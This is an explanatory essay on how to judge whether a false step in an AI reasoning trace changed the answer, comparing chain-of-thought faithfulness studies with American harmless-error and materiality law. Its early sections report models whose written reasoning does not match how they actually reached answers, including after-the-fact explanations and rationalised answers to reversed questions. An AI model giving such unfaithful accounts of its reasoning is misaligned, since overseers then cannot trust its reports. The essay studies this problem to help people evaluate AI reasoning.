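# Judging whether a flawed step in AI reasoning changed the outcome

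## What it means for a flawed step to matter

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, such as a user's question. It can answer immediately, or it can first write out its working, such as sums, recalled facts, and options it considers and then rejects. This working is called a chain of thought, and the working for one particular question is called a reasoning trace. Developers now train many models to write long traces because models answer more accurately after writing them, especially in mathematics.

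A flawed step is a line in a reasoning trace that is false, lacks support, or does not follow from the lines before it. The outcome is whatever the trace leads to, such as a number, a decision, or an action. Deciding whether a flawed step changed the outcome is separate from spotting the step, and often harder, because many flawed steps don't affect the outcome and some traces reach the right answer despite faulty reasoning.

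### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each cycle it reads everything written so far, beginning with the question, and produces one more token. The text, now one token longer, is the input to the next cycle. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ cycles, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "joined to". The same loop produces the trace and then the answer. Only the text carries over from one cycle to the next. (Engineers store some intermediate values to save time, but the model would compute the same values again from the text.) So a wrong line, once written, is part of the input to everything after it, the answer included.

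The trace is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they may add one word to the board before each reset. They would write down partial results to use after the reset, leave most of the mental arithmetic off the board, and perhaps use private abbreviations, so an outside observer could easily misread the board.

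Their arithmetic example is clearer. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from those before it. Suppose a program adds ten to every number it prints, subtracts ten whenever it reads one back, and subtracts ten from the last number before reporting it. It prints 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and correctly reports 42. None of the printed values is the correct Catalan number, but the calculation is sound. This thought experiment shows only that a line can be false when read as ordinary English and still serve its purpose in the calculation. How often ordinary traces work this way is an empirical question.

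### Faithful, plausible, load-bearing

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. The relevant information can pass through the chain of thought, or it can go directly from the question to the answer, bypassing the chain of thought. On the direct route, the chain of thought may look reasonable and even agree with the answer without having produced it.

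The steps a model describes don't always match the computation researchers find inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked afterwards how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers found a similar gap in working written before an answer. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation of which they could find no internal sign. For the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step that Claude had written down.

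This can happen even when nobody sets a trap for the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) put 4,834 pairs of reversed questions to 15 models and one pretrained baseline. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, an Argentine salt flat, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the river question 198 times out of 200, reasoning about hemispheres. It also answered No to the reverse question 126 times out of 200, arguing in the printed example that "south of" has no useful meaning between continents. An assessor who read only that second trace would find a bad argument followed by a wrong answer and would naturally blame the argument. More likely, the model was already leaning towards No before the argument began. Arcuschin and colleagues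 do not claim to have settled the direction of cause, since rewording a question may also change which facts a model recalls. The share of pairs showing this pattern ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, so the effect is real but rare in the better models of that generation.

The reasoning in these cases lacks what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. On their account, even an expert who reviews a trace by eye is judging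 its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

A step is load-bearing if the outcome causally depends on its content. This is a narrower idea than faithfulness, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) distinguishes the two. The numbers printed by the add-ten program are load-bearing, because changing one would change the result, but they do not mean what they appear to mean. A step can also be faithful without being load-bearing, as when a line accurately reports a calculation that the model made and then abandoned.

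Jia and Mu planted wrong steps in correct reasoning traces and made the model continue from there. Sometimes it ignored the planted step, sometimes it openly corrected it, and sometimes it followed the step to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, followed the step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level word problems, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Some of the difference arose because the word problems used different kinds of planted error, but the pattern held when they matched the kinds. Whether a flawed step affects the answer therefore depends a good deal on how hard the problem is for that model, which a reader can't tell from the step's wording.

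A step's wording can reveal little about its effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry trace in which the model twice stopped to check itself. It first suggested that it had made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error was in the coordinates of point A. The two lines read alike, but the first left the probability of the model's final answer unchanged, while the second, which exposed a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

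### Push, difference and support

People who ask whether a flawed step mattered may be asking any of three things.

They may want to know about push, meaning whether the step moved the model towards this answer. Du and colleagues define this exactly, as the probability that the model reaches the answer when it continues from just after the step, minus the probability when it continues from just before. For the check on point A, the difference is about 42 percentage points.

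They may instead be asking whether the outcome would have been different if the step had been right or absent. Showing that the step made an answer much more likely does not settle this, because the model might have reached that answer anyway. Before the check on point A, the model was already reaching the same answer in roughly half of its continuations.

People who ask whether a flawed step mattered may instead be asking about support, meaning whether the remaining reasons still justify the outcome once the step and everything that depends on it are removed. A competent reader can often answer this from the argument alone, without running the model. The answer doesn't show what the model would have done without the flawed step.

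A small sum pulls the three apart. Asked for 12 × 15 + 20, a model writes 190 for the product and then 200 for the total. The product should be 180, and 190 plus 20 should be 210, so there is a slip in each line. The total is nevertheless right. Suppose for the moment that the addition slip consists of losing ten:

| Product slip | Addition slip | Product written | Total written |
|---|---|---|---|
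| no | no | 180 | 200 |
| yes | no | 190 | 210 |
| no | yes | 180 | 190 |
| yes | yes | 190 | 200 |

Either slip alone would have made the answer wrong, but together they cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 200. The product slip, which gave 190 instead of 180, pushed the model away from 200, since correct addition from 190 gives 210. Yet the outcome would have differed without it, because the same addition slip starting from 180 gives 190. Once the 190 is removed, nothing in the written reasoning supports 200, even though 200 is correct and anyone can redo the sum.

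Whether the flawed step made a difference also depends on what the assessor holds fixed. If the assessor replaces 190 with 180 and lets the model write the rest afresh, the model will probably add correctly and arrive at 200 again. The model may also never have lost a ten, having worked out 200 straight from the question and ignored the 190. In that case, correcting the product changes nothing. The two written lines are the same whether the model lost a ten or ignored the 190.

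*Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of how models compose many small steps, names three kinds of error. A local error is a wrong result computed from correct inputs, like the 190 here. A propagation error comes from a correct computation on wrong inputs, as 210 would have. A restoration error is a correct value from an incorrect computation, like the 200. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working, which *Faith and Fate* interprets as a sign of memorization. That figure is too old to apply to current models. Arcuschin and colleagues tested five later models on standard mathematics and science questions and found silently corrected errors in at most 2.14% of correct responses. They attributed even these to the models probably having seen the questions in training. In one example, GPT-4o defined a number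 of bananas by the impossible equation y = 2 × y, then used the right number, 140, two steps later without comment.

If the model openly marks 190 as wrong and recomputes, the wrong line is consistent with the right answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) therefore does not count that kind of recovery as evidence of unfaithfulness.

### Where the answer makes a difference

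Someone who gets a correct answer wants to know whether to trust it and others like it, and two errors that cancel out give no reason to. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied source material, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to that material (rather than to the model's inner workings) still reached the correct answer. In one example, the model fell back on memorized knowledge that happened to match the expected answer. In another, it partly recognized its mistake and adjusted. Only the second example gives any reason for confidence in how the model handles its sources. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for discounting an unreliable output than for certifying a correct one, which seems right.

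Repairing a wrong answer requires finding the step that made the difference, which may not be the most visible error. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) maps traces as networks in which each step points to the later steps that use it. In the reasoning models studied, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Fixing an error at random would usually achieve nothing, and in the sum above, fixing the product but not the lost ten would turn a right answer into a wrong one. However, these percentages describe the argument as written, and other language models judged which step uses which. Lee and colleagues also checked the links against a measure of how strongly one step affects the model's production of another. That measure predicted the links no better than linking each step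 to its nearest neighbours did. The percentages are therefore better evidence about support than about push or difference.

The stakes are clearest when the outcome is a decision about a person. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be "the worst-case scenario". Suppose the explanation cites a conviction that the defendant never had. The defendant will ask whether the prediction would have been different without it, and a reviewer may also ask whether the other grounds are enough to support the prediction. If the false conviction did not affect the prediction, deleting it corrects the record, but the explanation still omits the prediction's real basis.

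The law is a useful model here because courts have long had to judge the effect of trial errors without observing the jury's deliberations. When a jury has heard evidence it should not have heard, an appeal court must decide whether the error was harmless, meaning that it did not affect the result enough to undo it. American federal courts mostly cannot ask the jurors. When someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes evidence of what jurors said in deliberations, with written exceptions for improper outside information, outside influence and mistakes on the verdict form. Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *Warger v. Shauers* (2014) applied the rule against an injured motorcyclist who had lost his case and had a juror's sworn statement that the foreperson spoke of her daughter's fatal road accident. Courts have had to develop their standards without that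 kind of evidence, and an assessor who cannot assume that a trace accurately reports the model's reasoning is in a similar position. The comparison is weak on testing, because no court can repeat the same trial with one sentence of testimony removed; a retrial brings a new jury and witnesses who have testified before. Someone with access to the model can restart it from the line before the flaw, hundreds of times if necessary, and count how often the outcome changes.

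## Harmless error: what courts ask and who must prove it

In the later nineteenth century, English and American appeal courts overturned judgments for almost any mistake at trial. Parliament passed statutes to stop this in 1873 and 1907. Greabe (2016) recounts in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited* that English judges largely ignored both, even though English law allowed no second trial after a conviction was overturned. In the United States a retrial usually followed, and the Supreme Court later described the criminal trial of those years as "a game for sowing reversible error in the record". Congress responded to these reversals in 1919 by ordering federal courts to disregard errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights", but it left the courts to work out which errors those were.

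### Three leading cases

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the first full answer in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). Simon Brown took a five per cent commission for arranging government-backed home-improvement loans for people who wanted the money for something else. Prosecutors charged thirty-two people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence proved at least eight separate ones, and most of the people in them were connected to the others only through Brown. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that there was one conspiracy, and that what any member did or said could count against all of them. The jury convicted seven defendants.

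The Supreme Court reversed the convictions, which the court below had upheld partly because the defendants' guilt was "so manifest". Justice Rutledge wrote that appeal judges should ask what effect the error had, or may reasonably be taken to have had, on the jury that sat, given everything else that happened at the trial. They should not decide whether a defendant is guilty or guess whether a new jury would convict. A conviction must be reversed if the error had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict, or if the judge is left in grave doubt about whether it did, even if the untainted evidence could support a conviction. The Court had found the same kind of mismatch harmless in an earlier case, where two conspiracies were proved instead of one. In this case there were eight, and the Court thought the danger of jurors carrying guilt over from one group to another was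 too great.

The bar for finding an error harmful may be lower than the phrase "substantial and injurious" suggests. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeal court, cautioned that an error less likely to have done harm than the one in *Kotteakos* is not necessarily harmless. It relied on an earlier passage in *Kotteakos*, under which a judge must be able to say "with fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the judgment.

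Twenty-one years later, in *Chapman v. California* (1967), the Court set a stricter standard for breaches of the Constitution. A jury had convicted Ruth Elizabeth Chapman and Thomas LeRoy Teale of robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither had testified. California law then allowed the prosecutor to comment on their silence, and he did so throughout his argument. He told jurors, for example, that only the defendants could explain why Chapman had bought two guns, and that they had chosen not to. The judge told jurors they could draw unfavourable inferences from the silence. Shortly after the trial, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such comments penalized defendants for using their right to remain silent. California's highest court accepted that the trial had breached this right but upheld both convictions, in Teale's case because it considered the proof of guilt overwhelming.

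In *Chapman*, the Supreme Court rejected the defendants' argument that every constitutional error requires a new trial. It held that the side that benefited from the error must prove, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The prosecution had a reasonably strong circumstantial case, but fair-minded jurors might well have acquitted without the comments, so the Court reversed both convictions. Later decisions kept the *Chapman* standard for constitutional errors and the *Kotteakos* standard for other errors. Courts do not apply harmless-error review to a small group of errors, covered later.

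In *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), the prosecutor had also used the defendant's silence against him, after the police had warned him of his right to it. The case reached the Supreme Court on collateral review, a separate challenge that a prisoner brings after the ordinary appeals are over. Federal courts had applied *Chapman* at that stage too, but the Court told them to use the *Kotteakos* test when reviewing state convictions. *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (Wetmore, 2026) lists the Court's reasons: respect for the state courts and for convictions that had already survived an appeal, the value of finality, and the difficulty of retrying a case years later. Brecht lost under the weaker test because the improper remarks were limited and the evidence against him was compelling.

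### Who loses when the effect is uncertain

Often nobody can tell what effect an error had, and the burden of proof then determines which side loses. Under *Chapman*, the prosecution loses if there is any reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, while under *Kotteakos* a conviction can survive some doubt, but not grave doubt.

Two federal appeal courts quoted by Greabe have turned *Kotteakos* into a question of what is more likely than not. One overturns the judgment unless the error probably made no material difference, while the other upholds it unless the error probably did make one. These rules give different results only when the probabilities are exactly balanced or the judges cannot estimate them, but that may not be rare for errors whose effect nobody observed. Roger Traynor, a California judge who wrote a short book on the subject in 1970, proposed a standard between *Kotteakos*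 and *Chapman*, under which a court should reverse unless it was "highly probable" that the error had not affected the judgment. Greabe would apply that standard to both constitutional and ordinary errors.

The burden also depends on whether the defence objected at the time, which lawyers call preserving the objection. If it did, the prosecution must normally show that the error was harmless. If it did not, a federal appeal court reviews only for "plain error". According to Wetmore, the error must have been evident, must have affected the defendant's substantial rights, and must seriously undermine the fairness, integrity or reputation of the proceedings. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), the Supreme Court put the burden of showing prejudice on the defendant in such cases. Two defendants can therefore suffer the same error, with the same uncertainty about its effect, and get opposite results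 because only one of their lawyers objected. The rule encourages prompt objections, which give the judge a chance to correct mistakes during the trial, and discourages lawyers from saving errors for the appeal.

Not every court divides the burden this way. Connecticut required James Tillman to show that an error in the jury instructions had probably affected the outcome. Under the House of Representatives' report on the 1919 statute, the burden depended on the kind of error. A party complaining of a technicality had to show harm, but if an error would naturally prejudice a party, the side defending the verdict had to justify it.

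Anyone assessing an AI system's reasoning also has to decide who loses if the tests are inconclusive. Suppose an organization uses a model to refuse an application, and the reasoning trace contains a false statement about the applicant. The applicant probably never saw the trace, so she had no chance to object, and she can't rerun the model. The organization could have read the trace and can run the tests. By the reasoning in *Chapman*, the organization should have to prove the error harmless, since it is relying on a result that the error may have helped to produce. A user who noticed a wrong line, said nothing and accepted the answer has a weaker claim to that protection.

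### This verdict, or a guilty defendant

Judges agree more on the wording of these standards than on what to look at when applying them. Some ask whether the error influenced the verdict. Others call the error harmless if the remaining evidence convinces them that the defendant was guilty.

*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) quotes the clearest statement of the effect-on-the-verdict approach, from *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993). A court must look at the verdict the jury actually returned, and may uphold it only if it was "surely unattributable to the error". The trial judge had given the jury a faulty definition of reasonable doubt, so the jury had never validly found Sullivan guilty. The Supreme Court refused to uphold the conviction by predicting what a properly instructed jury would have done.

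Guilt has nevertheless played a large part in other decisions. In *Harrington v. California* (1969), the jury heard statements from people the defendant had no proper chance to question. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the other evidence against him was overwhelming. Greabe treats the case as one about duplication, in which the tainted evidence only repeated what the jury had learned from proper sources. Duplication matters on either approach, because a jury that has already learned a fact from a reliable witness has less need of the improper evidence, and the reliable witness's testimony is also evidence of guilt.

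The Supreme Court's *Neder v. United States* (1999) went further. The judge at Ellis Neder's fraud trial had failed to let the jury decide whether the false statements on his tax returns were material, which the prosecution had to prove. The Court asked whether it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt that a rational jury would have found him guilty without the error. It concluded that it was, reasoning that no jury could have considered the substantial income he left off his returns immaterial, and that he had not contested the point. Since the actual jury had never decided whether the statements were material, the Court was predicting what a hypothetical jury would have done.

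The main argument for sticking to the actual verdict is that the Constitution gives the decision about guilt to a jury. Epps, in *The Right Approach to Harmless Error*, imagines a trial judge who denies a defendant a jury, and an appeal court that upholds the conviction because he is guilty anyway. That seems plainly wrong, however strong the evidence. Another worry is that judges may overlook how other people might have reacted to the error. Rutledge warned in *Kotteakos* that they must allow for this, and that it is easy to forget "when the sense of guilt comes strongly from the record".

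The argument for considering guilt is that a new trial that only ends in the same conviction puts witnesses through a second ordeal and wastes court time. If the new trial comes many years later, evidence may have disappeared and a guilty person may go free. The Court in *Neder* spoke of balancing society's interest in punishing the guilty against the method by which courts decide guilt. *Chapman* itself calls harmless-error rules very useful for stopping small errors from undoing convictions. Wetmore, who wants the doctrine reformed, accepts that it avoids costly retrials of people who are probably guilty. He adds that if courts found it harder to call an error harmless, they might become less willing to admit that an error had occurred.

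The strength of the evidence is also one of the few clues an appeal court has to what moved the jury. Garrett points out that an improper remark is more likely to tip a close case than a strong one, and Rutledge thought that judging an error's effect without regard to the outcome would be almost like working in a vacuum. It makes sense for courts to look at the other evidence, but they are mistaken if they conclude from its strength alone that the error was harmless, without asking how the jury probably used the improper material. Greabe finds that the Supreme Court does ask this in its more carefully reasoned cases, where it weighs the tainted material against the rest of the record, but that its looser statements about overwhelming evidence come close to the "correct result" test that *Chapman* rejected.

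Epps and Greabe also disagree about what a harmless error is. Epps treats the rule against using certain evidence as a right not to be convicted because of it, so if the evidence made no difference, there was no violation. Greabe holds that the violation happened at the trial and the court is only deciding whether it deserves a remedy. Greabe's view is better for assessing AI reasoning, because a false step that had no effect on this answer is still false, and the same mistake may change a later one.

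### What the DNA cases show

DNA testing has let researchers check some of these judgments about guilt. Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States who had been convicted of rape or murder and were later cleared by DNA tests. For comparison, he matched their cases, except those that ended in a death sentence, with cases from the same state and period that had the same charges but no DNA test. The percentages below cover only cases with a written court decision.

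| Court's ruling | Exonerated people (133) | Comparison cases (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Any ruling that an error was harmless | 32% (43 people) | 26% |
| Claim valid, but error harmless | 16% (21 people) | 11% |
| Claim not valid, and error harmless in any case | 14% (18 people) | 9% |
| Evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 10% (13 people) | 8% |

The 32 percent figure, which Wetmore repeats, is therefore a share of the 133 exonerees whose cases had written decisions, not of all 200. Wetmore also gives the percentages in the right-hand column as results for the 200 exonerees, but in Garrett's study they describe the comparison cases.

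The 16 percent figure is arguably more informative, because in those cases the finding of harmlessness decided the claim. In the other cases, courts often rejected the claim and added that any error would have been harmless anyway. Courts accepted at least one claim from about sixty of the exonerated people, but for roughly a third of them a court still refused relief because the error was harmless.

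These figures show that judges can be confident of guilt and wrong. They don't show what share of harmless-error rulings are wrong, because Garrett started with people known to be innocent and looked back at how courts had ruled in their cases. Measuring that share would require a fair sample of harmless-error rulings and a way to find out how many of the defendants were innocent. DNA can't do that for most crimes, because the culprit usually leaves nothing to test. The gap between 32 and 26 percent is also small enough to be chance in groups of this size, and some people in the comparison group may be innocent too. Leaving out death-penalty cases, courts overturned the convictions of 9 percent of the exonerated people and 10 percent of the comparison group, so they were no better at rescuing people now known to be innocent.

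Innocence doesn't prove that a particular error caused the conviction, either. A Connecticut jury convicted James Tillman of kidnapping and sexual assault in 1989, largely because the victim identified him. On appeal he challenged, among other things, the judge's instructions on that identification, and the court held that any error in them would not have changed the result. DNA cleared him in 2006. Wetmore concludes that the errors the court dismissed had contributed to the conviction, but the DNA shows only that Tillman was not the source of the biological evidence. The jury might have believed the victim whatever the judge had told them. If so, the instruction was harmless in *Sullivan*'s sense even though Tillman was innocent. The exonerations are strong evidence against excusing errors because the defendant "was guilty anyway", but much weaker evidence about whether courts judge an error's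 influence correctly.

Ron Williamson's case shows how far judges can differ over the same evidence. An Oklahoma jury convicted him of murder in 1988, based partly on a dream he had described, which prosecutors presented as a confession. In 1991 the state's criminal appeal court found errors in the trial but held that the other evidence outweighed them. Garrett records that a federal judge overturned the conviction in 1995, citing the weakness of the case, and that the federal appeal court agreed in 1997, calling the evidence "largely circumstantial and hardly overwhelming". DNA then cleared Williamson before his retrial and pointed to one of the prosecution's witnesses. Wetmore instead dates the end of the conviction to these DNA results, in 1999.

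The evidence that remains after an error may also depend on the error. Christopher Tapp confessed to a murder in Idaho after long interrogations in which the police gave him details of the crime. An appeal court ruled that the police had violated his rights in taking his statements on four days, but held the error harmless, partly because he had repeated his admissions in later interviews. Those admissions followed the same pressure, and he was innocent. Wetmore argues that courts often overlook this contamination. A suggestive police line-up early in an investigation can shape later identifications and even confessions, so a judge who sets aside only the line-up will still be counting its effects. Similarly, if a model writes a false figure in its reasoning and repeats it in three later lines, those lines are not three independent reasons for the answer.

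### Two tests for AI

For a reasoning trace, the two approaches become separate tests of whether the step produced the answer and whether the answer is right regardless of the step. Appeal courts tend to blur these tests because the trial record is nearly all they have for either. Someone assessing an AI can often run them separately. They can change the step and rerun the model to see what the step did, and check the answer against something outside the trace, such as a measurement or a fresh calculation.

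In the sum from the previous section, anyone can confirm the total of 200 in seconds, whether or not the wrong 190 affected it. That is enough for someone who needs only this answer, but deciding whether to trust the model with a thousand similar questions requires testing the step too.

In a third test, which resembles *Neder*'s rational jury, the assessor removes the error and has the same model or a different one work through the problem again. The test is useful, but it's easy to read too much into agreement between runs. Twelve people in Garrett's study won new trials after an appeal, and new juries convicted them again before DNA cleared them. Similarly, a model may give the same answer every time because it keeps making the same mistake.

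The arguments from cost and finality apply only partly to AI reasoning. A new run costs far less than a new trial and doesn't depend on witnesses' fading memories, so there is less reason to guess at an error's effect when someone can test it. Throwing out every answer that had a flawed step behind it would still be wasteful, since most of the erroneous steps that Lee and colleagues mapped did not lead to the final answer.

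Many of the decisions people most want to challenge, such as the ranking of job applicants or the length of a prison sentence, have no correct answer that anyone can look up. The assessor can still test whether the false step changed the result. But to argue that the decision was right anyway, she has to weigh the remaining reasons, much as Oklahoma's judges did in Ron Williamson's case.

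## Materiality: how much difference is enough, and striking out the false part

Courts ask whether an error was harmless after they have found an error. But if someone has lied to a decision-maker or withheld a document, a court often has to judge how important the lie or omission was to decide whether anyone broke a rule. Lawyers call this importance materiality. American law has several standards for it, which differ in how much influence on the decision the complaining side must show.

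### From a possible effect to a likely one

The lowest standard comes from *Kungys v. United States* (1988). In 1982 the government sued to revoke the citizenship that Juozas Kungys had gained in 1954. It alleged that he had helped to execute more than 2,000 Lithuanian civilians, most of them Jewish, but the trial court found the admissible evidence insufficient. The government also relied on the fact that he had given a false date and place of birth, which he eventually admitted. The Supreme Court held that a lie is material if it has a "natural tendency to influence" the official decision.

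Justice Scalia's opinion shows how little this requires. Suppose the truth might have prompted an investigation, which might have turned up a reason to refuse citizenship. Scalia wrote that it would make little difference whether those two chances were 100 and 20 percent or 30 and 30 percent. In the second case, the truth had only a 9 percent chance of exposing such a reason. *Elements Of Perjury*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, adds that false testimony can be material even if it misled nobody.

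Kungys nevertheless won on materiality. Scalia, writing on this point for only three justices, found that neither the date nor the place of birth affected whether Kungys qualified for citizenship. He also found that the government had not shown that the true details would have led officials to a fact that did. The standard required only a small effect, but the government had to prove that effect by "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence.

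*Napue v. Illinois* (1959) concerned a lie that the prosecutor knew about. Henry Napue was tried for a murder in a Chicago cocktail lounge. The main witness against him, George Hamer, was serving 199 years for the same murder. Hamer told the jury that nobody had promised him anything for testifying. The prosecutor had promised to recommend a shorter sentence, but he let the answer stand. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the conviction because jurors already knew that a public defender had offered to do what he could for Hamer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because jurors who knew that the promise came from the prosecutor might have concluded that Hamer was inventing evidence to please him.

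Under *Napue*, a court must overturn a conviction if there is any reasonable likelihood that the false testimony affected the verdict. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), Justice Blackmun equated this with the *Chapman* standard, so the prosecution must in effect prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the lie did not contribute to the verdict. He said the rule is strict because using known perjury involves prosecutorial misconduct and damages the trial's search for the truth.

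The Court applied *Napue* again in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justin Sneed beat a hotel owner to death in 1997. To avoid a death sentence, he testified that the hotel's manager, Richard Glossip, had offered him money to do it. No other witness and no physical evidence showed that Glossip had arranged the murder. Sneed also told the jury that he had asked for cold medicine in jail and got lithium, and that he had never seen a psychiatrist. A jail psychiatrist had prescribed the lithium for bipolar disorder, and the prosecution did not correct him. Oklahoma's attorney general later asked for a new trial. The state's criminal appeals court refused, but the Supreme Court ordered one.

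Five justices gave two reasons why Sneed's lie about a prescription was material to the question of who planned the murder. First, jurors could convict Glossip only if they believed Sneed, and a correction would have shown them that he was willing to lie to them under oath. Second, the disorder he had been diagnosed with, combined with drug use, could have made him violent without anyone's encouragement, whereas prosecutors had portrayed him as harmless on his own. A lawyer the Court appointed to defend the state ruling argued that jurors already had so many reasons to distrust Sneed that one more would hardly have mattered. The majority replied that if his credibility was already that bad, no reasonable jury could have convicted Glossip on his word.

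Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Glossip*, would have asked only whether the content of the false testimony was material. The majority asked what would have happened if the prosecutor had corrected it in front of the jury, a test that also counts how exposing the lie would damage the rest of the witness's testimony. Scalia had refused to count similar damage in *Kungys*. The lower court had reasoned that Kungys's true birthplace would have contradicted his visa papers and made officials suspicious, but Scalia thought that only the true fact itself should count.

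Someone editing a reasoning trace can replace the false line with a true one without noting the change, or leave it in and add a line admitting the mistake. The admission may lead the model to recheck its other lines, so the two edits can produce different answers.

### Why less than an even chance can be enough

After a Florida judge sentenced him to death, David Washington argued in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984) that his lawyer should have gathered more evidence about his character and mental state. The Court said that a defendant making such a claim must show a "reasonable probability" of a different result without the lawyer's errors, meaning a probability high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

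The Court chose this standard after rejecting one as too weak and another as too strong. Showing "some conceivable effect" was not enough, because almost everything a lawyer does has one. Likewise, even a harmless change of wording in a trace may slightly alter the chance of each answer. But the Court did not require the defendant to show that the errors more likely than not changed the result. Courts use that test when new evidence turns up after a trial that was otherwise fair. A defendant whose lawyer failed him lacked one of the safeguards that make a verdict reliable, so the Court thought he should have less to prove.

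If a verdict had a 40 percent chance of being different without the error, it would probably have been the same, but few people would want to rely on it. The Court has never attached a number to "reasonable probability", and in *Strickland* it expected the difference between that standard and "more likely than not" to matter only "in the rarest case". That is probably right for judges, who can't reliably tell a 40 percent chance from a 60 percent one. The difference matters more often for AI, because an assessor can rerun a model and count how often the outcome changes.

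The Court ruled against Washington. It thought the missing evidence would have made little difference and might even have hurt him by letting in his criminal record. An assessor who corrects a line in a trace should likewise account for all the consequences of the correction, including those that favour the original answer.

A majority of the justices adopted the same standard in *Bagley* for evidence that prosecutors withhold. Two security guards had testified against Hughes Bagley without the defence knowing that the government might reward them. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) explained how to apply the standard. Curtis Kyles was sentenced to death for shooting Dolores Dye in a New Orleans supermarket car park. The state had withheld a good deal of evidence, including one eyewitness's first description of the killer as a man of medium build, about five feet five inches tall. Kyles was thin and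 about six feet tall, but the description fitted the informant who had led the police to him. Another eyewitness told police on the day that he had not seen the shooting, but later testified that he had. The informant had given the police several inconsistent stories, and a police list of cars parked at the scene did not include Kyles's.

The federal appeal court had largely considered these items one at a time and found each unimportant. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, ordered a new trial because the items together undermined confidence in the verdict. For example, suppose a jury has a 5 percent chance of not convicting, and each of three withheld items would cut the odds of conviction by two thirds. Any one item would raise the chance of not convicting to about 14 percent, but all three together would raise it to about 59 percent. An assessor who corrects the false lines of a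 trace one at a time can miss their combined effect in the same way.

The Court also noted in *Kyles* that a reasonable probability is harder to show than the harm required by *Kotteakos*. From easiest to hardest for the complaining side to meet, the standards are therefore a natural tendency to influence, any reasonable likelihood, *Kotteakos* harm, reasonable probability, and more likely than not. The first differs slightly from the others because it concerns what such a lie tends to do rather than what would have happened in the particular case.

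### Striking out the false statement

For some decisions, courts remove the falsehood and examine what remains. The leading American case is *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Detectives investigating a rape swore a statement (an affidavit) to get a warrant to search Jerome Franks's apartment. In it they claimed to have spoken personally with two people at his workplace, who said he usually wore clothes like those the victim had described. Franks's lawyer said both would deny having spoken to the detectives, and that what they might have told another officer was "somewhat different".

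The Supreme Court held that a judge must set aside any statement that the police knew to be false or made with reckless disregard for the truth. If the rest of the affidavit still shows probable cause, the level of suspicion a search requires, the warrant is valid. If it doesn't, the warrant is void and the prosecution can't use what the search found. Without the workplace conversations, the affidavit against Franks still included the victim's description, which the detectives said fitted him, and the fact that he lived within sight of her home. It also said that, while under arrest for another assault, he had remarked that he thought the charge concerned her. The Supreme Court left his challenge for the Delaware courts to resolve.

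Innocent and careless mistakes don't count under *Franks*, because the rule is meant to deter police dishonesty. An assessor has no reason to copy this limit, since a false line can have the same effect on a model's answer however it arose.

### Sending the decision back, or predicting it

When a government agency gives a bad reason for a decision, an American court usually can't uphold the decision for a better reason that the agency didn't give. The Supreme Court laid down this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a case about the agency that regulates the securities markets, and restated it when the case returned in 1947.

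The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023). The corporation, a federal agency known as the FDIC, had removed Harry Calcutt as head of a Michigan bank, barred him from banking and fined him $125,000. A federal appeal court found two legal errors in the decision but upheld the sanctions because, after reviewing the record itself, it found substantial evidence for them. The Supreme Court reversed and told the appeal court to send the case back to the FDIC. Howe (2023), in *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order*, reports that even the government's lawyer agreed that the appeal court should have sent it back.

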